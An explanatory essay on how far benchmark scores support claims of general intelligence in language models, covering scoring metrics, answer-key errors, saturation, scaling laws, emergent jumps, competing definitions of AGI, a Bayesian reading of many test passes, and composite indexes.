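# Benchmark Scores as Evidence of General Intelligence, and How to Read Sudden Capability Jumps in Language Models

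## Benchmarks, scale and the meanings of general intelligence

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers train models on enormous amounts of writing, after which they can answer questions, write code or carry on a conversation. Researchers judge how good a model is mostly by testing it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and a battery is a collection of benchmarks covering different subjects or skills.

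Scores on most well-known benchmarks have climbed steeply since 2020, often past the human average, and some researchers read this as a sign of general intelligence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to a common habit behind that reading, which is to report a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself. A model that does well on a set of mathematics problems, for example, is said to "have" mathematical reasoning. Some scores also stay at chance level as developers build larger models and then rise sharply, and people disagree about how much of the jump reflects a change in the model and how much comes from the way it is measured.

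### Test items and their scoring

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One of its high-school mathematics items asks for the length of the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 as options A to D. The right answer is 76, option B. (Anyone who just subtracts 25 from 100 lands on A.)

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) sets out a scoring method that needs no human reader. The model receives the question, sometimes after a few solved examples, and assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D coming next in the text. The letter with the highest probability counts as its answer. The rule that turns a model's outputs into a score is called the metric, and this one gives no credit for being close. If the correct answer is B, a model that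 puts 30% on B and 31% on A gets zero, the same score as a model that puts nothing on B.

Chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn, is 25% on MMLU. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it should score k + (1 − k)/4. On that simple assumption, GPT-3 knew about a quarter of the answers. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, relying partly on educated guesses where they had no data from real test-takers.

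GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, gives no answer options, so guessing would score close to zero. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person eats. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) judged each answer only on whether the final number was correct. A model could therefore get full marks for faulty working that happened to reach 6, and none for good working with a slip at the end.

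The answer key can be wrong too. In another example problem printed by Cobbe and colleagues, six people at a party have 36 sodas. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the total and arrives at 11, so a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives a 42% rate of invalid questions for GSM8K, but that figure probably does not describe the whole benchmark. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of bad items among the fifty that a screening method ranked as most suspicious.

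Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. MMLU looked hard in 2020, but Stanford HAI now lists it among the tests on which leading models meet or exceed the human baseline. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI.

Models can reach human level on a benchmark without saturating it, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models on a benchmark by the statistical noise in that gap. They converted the result, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models' scores get closer together. They found high or very high saturation in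 29 of 60 benchmarks.

That count depends on how the saturation index treats test size. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%. The index is 0.70, just enough to count as high, because the formula treats the 10,000 questions as if there were only 100, to stop huge test sets from dominating the comparison. With all 10,000 counted, the same gap is about six standard errors wide and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change across their sample, the order of the benchmarks barely moved, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, so the result is more trustworthy as a ranking than as a count. Saturation also isn't always bad news. If a benchmark is a good test of some task, scores bunched near the top may just mean that models have mastered it.

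### Scale and loss

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The dataset used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained about 16 billion words, or about 23 billion tokens. A model's parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random. Training repeatedly makes small changes to them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text.

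Scale is the size of this training effort, measured in parameters, tokens of data or computing operations (FLOPs). The three are linked because each training token takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 10²³ operations.

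Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of 4.6.

What made scale so central to the field is that this loss falls smoothly and predictably as scale grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law, in which each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, provided that data and computing power are not the bottleneck. Later versions add a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted this one to data that they recovered from a graph by Hoffmann and colleagues:

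L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the floor. The second shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, so enlarging only one of them soon stops paying. The fit implies that the best use of a computing budget is around 20 tokens per parameter. Keeping to that ratio, the formula gives:

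| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.96 |

Each row uses 100 times as much compute as the row above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40, and the next lowers it by only 0.18. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 8% to 12% to 14%.

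The last row extrapolates beyond the models used to fit the formula, and the constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the floor at 1.69 because their fitting procedure stopped too early. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the scaling law as a local empirical model whose slopes can differ between regimes. Still, the general shape is one of the better established regularities in the field. The formula describes average error over all kinds of text, though. It has no term for arithmetic or law, and it does not give the loss at which a model will start to answer the question about Beth's cookies correctly.

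### Four meanings of general intelligence

People who argue about whether models have general intelligence often mean different things by the term, and evidence that a model has one kind may be nearly useless for showing that it has another.

Breadth is probably the most common meaning of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a more practical version from Morris and colleagues, who measure breadth by the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Showing breadth requires a stated threshold and a fair sample of tasks, and the sample is harder to get. MMLU covers 57 subjects, which is broad for an exam, but it tests all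 of them with exam questions.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor, accounts for much of that shared variation. This kind of generality can be seen only across a population, so no single model's results can establish it. It also doesn't require high ability. If three models scored 10%, 20% and 30% on every test in a battery, one factor would explain all the differences between them, though none of them could do very much. Evidence of general intelligence in this sense would have to include scores from many models on varied tests, plus some reason to think that the factor is a cause inside the models. The scores alone aren't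 enough because models learn from overlapping text and newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, and either fact could produce the correlations by itself.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and how much practice it had. High scores on known tasks don't establish this efficiency, because developers can produce skill at those tasks with enough training data. Measuring it would require tasks that the developers had not seen, as well as an account of the system's prior knowledge and experience. Such an account is hard to give for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

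*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the remaining standard, defining AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of an educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, leaves out physical skill, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system that could not retain anything new would still score 90% if it were perfect at everything else.

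*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile across ten faculties instead of a single total. Its protocol calls for private tasks and for a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who take the tasks under the same conditions as the AI systems. Most published comparisons fall well short of this. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition.

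A system can count as generally intelligent under one of these meanings but not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones checked the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It held only under a definition based on task performance, not under definitions based on human psychological testing or skill acquisition. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the details are open to challenge, but the disagreement between definitions doesn't depend on them.

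### From answers to the world

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. A bathroom scale can be precise and still be a poor measure of health. For GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

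The argument from scores to general intelligence moves from answers on individual items to a benchmark score, then to a named ability, then to a general ability, and finally to performance in the world. If any of these steps fails, the argument fails.

A model's GSM8K score depends on the metric and on a correct answer key. Treating that score as a measure of "mathematical reasoning" also assumes that models solve the problems by reasoning. Contamination (the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data) is one way this assumption can fail. A test can also cover too little of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams taken without a calculator, which use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so good results are weak evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers.

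Whether mathematical reasoning is evidence of general ability depends on which of the four meanings of general intelligence is meant. A claim of breadth requires evidence of many more abilities, and a claim of learning efficiency requires a different kind of test.

Bean and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that their AGI score does not directly predict automation. Researchers can still test whether benchmark scores predict useful work by checking whether models with higher scores do better at actual jobs. A benchmark might predict this even if nobody could say what ability it measures.

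### Scores that leap

When researchers compare models of increasing size, a score sometimes stays near chance and then jumps. MMLU provided an early example. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on it. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. Anyone extrapolating from the three smaller models would have expected the largest to score near chance too. Researchers call an ability that appears in this way emergent.

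The largest model had not necessarily acquired something that the others lacked entirely. There was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steady climb across that gap would have produced the same four scores. The metric could also have hidden progress, because a model's probability for the right letter can rise a long way before that letter becomes its top choice. Even then, scores depended on more than size. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%, and a version with 60 million parameters scored 29.3%.

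None of this rules out a real change inside the model. The practical worry is that jumps may come without warning. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that if models suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain scale, this would be harder to handle than a gradual improvement. Metrics that give partial credit can make some leaps look smooth, but CSET notes that researchers devised them after seeing the jumps, and a forecaster would need them beforehand.

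## The argument that passing many tests shows generality

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess, so success at one task is poor evidence of general intelligence. A narrow trick can get a system through one test, but it is much harder to think of one that would get the same system through a law exam, a programming task, a translation and a newly written riddle. According to the argument from breadth, when one system passes many tests that have little in common, the best explanation seems to be a general ability that it uses on all of them.

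People who use "generality" to mean only breadth make a more modest claim. They treat the tests a model passes as a sample of that breadth, so their argument depends only on whether the sample is fair. It helps to separate this from the claim that a general ability explains the passes, because an objection to one may not apply to the other.

### The argument from 2023 to 2026

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had early access to GPT-4, made this argument in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). As Krakauer recounts, they showed that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They wanted novel tasks because a model's training data may include the standard tests. They therefore made up strange requests, such as a proof with every line rhyming that there are infinitely many prime numbers. GPT-4's training data is unlikely to have contained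 many examples of these. However, the testers picked the tasks themselves. Although they also reported failures, for example at planning ahead, selected examples don't show how often the model would succeed on tasks drawn at random.

Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that models are general in the topics they can discuss, the tasks they can do, the media they can handle, the languages they can use, and their ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples. Their argument depends mostly on this last ability. For example, a user can ask for "equiantonyms", which are opposites with the same number of letters, such as "fast" and "slow", and a model can try to supply some although nobody trained it to. Earlier systems could do only what their engineers had planned for. Agüera y Arcas and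 Norvig consider this a real break, even though they think of general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions rather than something a system either has or lacks.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the essay to many earlier predictions that proved premature. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky apparently thought a summer's work would solve computer vision. That record is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't explain how the models managed the tasks.

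In February 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks renewed the claim in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their fields are philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, which includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had already reached the second tier. They don't require the third, since few humans reach it, and they don't require perfection or mastery of every field. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily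 Nous, they grant that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and that no single test is decisive. They think evidence accumulates, as it does when people judge one another.

Company leaders now make the claim too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so it is hard to tell what evidence would count against their claims.

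### Ten passes in Bayesian terms

Bayes' rule shows how far a set of passes should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a general system would pass any given test with probability 0.9, and a system that isn't general would pass with probability 0.3. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the system is general by 0.9/0.3, or 3.

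Now suppose a system passes ten tests whose results are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the system was general, one result wouldn't help us predict the next. Together, the ten passes multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. Someone who initially gave generality a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, would end at odds of nearly 600 to 1 in favour.

Almost all of that comes from assuming the tests are independent. Suppose instead that each system passes either all ten tests or none. A general system passes all ten with probability 0.9, and other systems pass all ten with probability 0.3 because their developers trained them on exams of that kind. The first pass still multiplies the odds that the system is general by 3, but the other nine add nothing because the first already guarantees them.

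Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Say that a system that isn't general has a small probability c of having had training that covers the whole battery, in which case it does as well as a general one. Otherwise it passes each test with probability 0.3, independently. The likelihood ratio for ten passes is then

0.9^10 / (c × 0.9^10 + (1 − c) × 0.3^10)

With c at 1%, this comes to just under 100. It can never rise above 1/c, however many tests the battery contains.

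| How a non-general system might pass all ten | Likelihood ratio | Probability of generality, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate pieces of luck | 59,049 | 99.8% |
| A 1% chance of training that covers the whole battery, otherwise luck | about 100 | 50% |
| A 30% chance of one cause that produces all ten passes | 3 | 2.9% |

Sceptics therefore need only one rival explanation that covers all the passes, and it doesn't have to be very likely. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves concede a possible one, that developers often tune a model narrowly to the exact types of question on an exam. Contamination could also explain the passes.

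Developers could also have built up many separate skills, one for each kind of thing that people test. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) describes such a system as an archipelago of experts and argues that it should still count as generally intelligent, because human intelligence also consists mainly of brittle expertise in particular domains. If that is right, this explanation challenges the claim that a single ability is behind the passes, but not the claim that the system is general in the sense of having a broad range of skills.

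The calculation also helps with choosing the next test. If exam training could already explain passes on the first ten exams, passing an eleventh adds almost no evidence of generality. In the middle row of the table, a pass on one made-up task that such training doesn't help with would raise the probability of generality from 50% to about 75%. The same reasoning supports using tests like the rhyming proof and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to be unfamiliar to the systems that take them.

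On the same figures, a failed test divides the odds by 7 (a probability of 0.1 against 0.7). If the tests are independent, nine passes and one failure still multiply the odds by about 2,800. Many passes can therefore outweigh an isolated failure if generality is thought of as a hidden cause, but not if it is defined as matching people on every task.

### Choosing what to test

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any finite set of tests could stand for general ability. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything. Its rooms contain only an assortment of things, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks.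 Somebody put each collection together for particular reasons, yet researchers treat progress on it as progress towards general ability. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a podcast episode about Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, listed the paper among its references.

A finite sample can be informative. Pollsters learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people, but they have some idea of the population they are sampling. Nobody has a list of all tasks to draw from at random, and demonstrations of what a model can do tend to use tasks that are easy to set up and score.

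One way around this is to limit "everything" to what human minds do. Hendrycks and colleagues did this when they defined AGI, using a well-educated adult as the standard. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it from over a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It puts the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as associative memory, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one standard version lists 16 broad abilities and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. They made their ten areas from the rest, partly by splitting long-term memory into storage and retrieval.

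Nobody designed CHC to reach a verdict on AI, which is a point in its favour. Aguilera Briones adds that this independence doesn't extend to the way Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests and weighted the areas. Each area is worth ten points:

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
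| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
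| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points in each area are divided among narrower abilities. GPT-5, for example, scored 7 for on-the-spot reasoning: 2 for deduction, 2 out of a possible 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 0 for the kind of adaptation tested by card sorting. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let evaluators choose the best available tests of them, so developers have no fixed set of questions to train on. This also means that two evaluators can arrive at different totals.

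The scores are uneven because models do best in areas where training data is plentiful. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can also hide weaknesses. A model that can take in a whole codebase at once may seem to remember a project, but this approach fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. This is a problem for the argument from breadth, because one workaround could get a model through several tests and then fail on a longer task that none of them included.

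The 57% score is now old, and later models would probably do better. The Hendrycks and colleagues website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, relies on the published scores. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who helped write the definition, forecasts a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

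The meaning of a perfect score is also debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies, so many graduates might score lower. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers mostly hire people who have specialised in a job, and by that standard even a very capable all-round adult could be too low a bar. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile along with the total because averaging can hide a missing ability, an objection that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also raises.

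### Whether the tests measure the abilities

A good list of abilities is of little use if the tests don't measure them. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks is the broadest check of whether they do. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then discarded more by hand and answered 21 questions about each remaining paper.

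Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but experts widely agree on only 52.2% of those definitions. So about two in five benchmarks have a definition that most researchers would accept.

An argument that treats tests as a sample depends just as much on how their questions were chosen. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from easily available datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. They also found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Two benchmarks with different names can therefore share questions, which makes passes on them less independent than they look.

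These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also counts every benchmark once, however widely it is used, so it is better evidence about how researchers build benchmarks than about the particular ones people cite when they say AGI has arrived.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, have a more basic objection, which is that tests designed for humans may not measure the same thing in an AI system. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a defined group of people, and the link between answers and ability has support only for that group. A standard model of the link is

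X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on one item and ξ is the ability. The constant α sets the item's baseline score, λ is how strongly the score reflects the ability, and ε is noise. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores can mean different things for different groups. For example, reversing a list of numbers strains a person's memory, but a language model has the list in its input while it answers, so the item could have a large λ for people and a small one for models.

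Researchers can check this by estimating α and λ separately for people and for a large sample of models. Many studies don't, and some use tests that a model could hardly fail. Sühr and colleagues give the example of personality questionnaires, on which average human scores are near the middle of a five-point scale. Because some items are reverse-scored, a model that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle and looks human. The likelihood ratio for such a result is close to 1, so running more tests of this kind won't help.

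This is a strong objection to saying that a model has an IQ of 120 or an extraverted personality, but a much weaker objection to the modest claim about breadth. A model that solves the equations on a school exam has still solved them, even if it did not use the faculty that the exam measures in teenagers.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes a way to justify words like "reasoning" when researchers apply them to models. A nomological network is a set of stated, testable links between an ability and other things that researchers can measure. The proposal has four steps, and Freiesleben works through them for reasoning:

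1. Researchers write down the network before they build any test. Following CHC, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a sequence and solving a logical syllogism. It should go together with working memory and be roughly unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. They build a benchmark for each task, such as finding the next number in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. They check that its items represent the task, that the tested models haven't already seen them, and that other benchmarks of the same task give similar results.
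3. They combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and check across many models whether it correlates with the other abilities as the network predicts.
4. If it doesn't, they revise the benchmarks or the network.

The last step is the difficult one. GPT-5 scored 7 for on-the-spot reasoning but only 4 for working memory. If many models showed that gap, the tests could be flawed, or the human theory might not fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for building them are still immature. That seems reasonable for now, but there is a risk that researchers will keep adjusting tests until models look like people.

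Freiesleben also doesn't require reasoning to be something inside the model that causes its answers. A successful network would therefore justify calling a model a good reasoner and make its scores more useful for prediction, but wouldn't by itself show that one general ability explains why the model passes so many tests.

### Judging people and judging models

Chen and colleagues can reply to most of this by pointing to how we judge people. We credit a coworker with general intelligence after a few conversations and some competent work, without giving them a complete and validated set of tests or looking inside their head. Chen and colleagues consider it a double standard to demand more from a machine.

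Several common complaints about language models also apply to people. People make things up, misremember and have large gaps in their knowledge, so an error or a gap doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence. Human exams are also finite samples, so if Raji and colleagues' objection showed that tests can never support a conclusion about untested tasks, it would apply to medical licensing exams too.

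The argument fails because a tester already knows much more about a human candidate than about a model. Nearly all people can hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new job, so the bar exam only has to test whether a candidate knows the law. For a model, a pass would also have to be evidence of all those other abilities. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree that a pass isn't enough to show this, noting that the models of 2023 could pass professional exams without being fully qualified lawyers or doctors.

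The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in the discussion at Daily Nous. Shoppers can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but they would be right to look harder if they knew that many people were making convincing imitations. Maudlin counts knowledge of how something came about as part of the evidence, so he doesn't regard the extra scrutiny as bias. His example fits the calculation above, since training on human text and exam questions makes a rival explanation more likely.

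Maudlin's other example, a look-up table that stores a reply to every possible typed input, is less useful here. The table would pass any written test without being intelligent, which proves that behaviour can't guarantee intelligence. But the argument from breadth claims only that passing many tests makes generality probable, and no real system is likely to be a table larger than the visible universe.

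In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that similar outputs can come from very different processes. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. This is good evidence that agreement on one measure can hide an important difference. But the difference showed up in behaviour, so the experiment supports using more probing tests at least as much as it supports giving up on behavioural evidence.

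Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, thinks the comparison with people fails. We still only partly understand how the human mind works, whereas engineers know that a language model comes from optimising the prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the model does without appealing to intelligence.

Next-token prediction alone doesn't explain why later models pass these tests. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 also predicted tokens, and it scored at chance on MMLU. Later models may pass because of memorised answers, many separate skills or a general ability, and the fact that they predict tokens doesn't show which. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) likewise argues that, without further justification, calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't settle whether they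 have genuine cognition.

Part of the disagreement is over functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not what it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* comment to this theory. Someone who rejects it may accept every test result and still deny that the model is intelligent. The track record is the more useful part of the human comparison for those who only want to know what a model will be able to do next. People trust the bar exam because they have seen how those who pass it go on to perform, and researchers can collect the same kind of record for models.

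## How many benchmarks are combined into one score

A model soon has dozens of benchmark scores. People choosing between two models, or asking how much models have improved since 2023, usually want a single number, but no single benchmark can provide one for long. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, GSM8K was already nearly saturated in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 92%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both scored about 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so that test couldn't distinguish between them.

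A composite score combines results from many benchmarks. It can be calculated either by taking a weighted average of the results or by fitting a formula that places every model and every benchmark on the same scale.

### Averaging with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out a well-known average, the testing company's Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 has nine parts in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter:

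| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
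| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks through a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks the same way | 15% |
| | CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid inventing them (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 hard questions on knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

Most of these give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, the kind chess players get from their wins and losses against each other. To include it in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 therefore counts as 50%, and another 100 rating points add 0.75 to the index. Changing the divisor would change how much those 100 points add, just as changing the weight would.

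Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the OpenAI model a score of 57, against a median of 44 for comparable models. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, entered the index in second place in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall. Raschka, who writes about language models, breaks this down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score but twice the science score.

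A combined score can also change when the models stay the same. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61, Claude Fable 5 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, and Opus 5 rose to 63. By version 4.3 in September, Artificial Analysis had introduced harder tests, and the three models scored 51, 50 and 47. Their order was the same as in July, but the gap between first and third had grown from two points to four.

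Small differences are less dependable because they can change when the index is revised. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the index when the model came out. After one revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead, and version 4.3 increased the lead to 6. The same revision turned Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra into a tie at 53.

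The test results don't show which weights are right. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted weight towards agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools. The company also publishes separate indexes for individual professions, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases each index's weights on how often each capability comes up in that profession's work. This is a sensible way to choose weights, but it produces a different index for accountants than for lawyers.

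An earlier overhaul had removed three staple benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. VentureBeat attributed this to tests going out of date almost as fast as models improve. Frequent replacement keeps the index useful for comparing current models but makes it a poor record of progress over several years.

### Fitting a common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is better suited to comparisons over long periods because models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that Google DeepMind funded.

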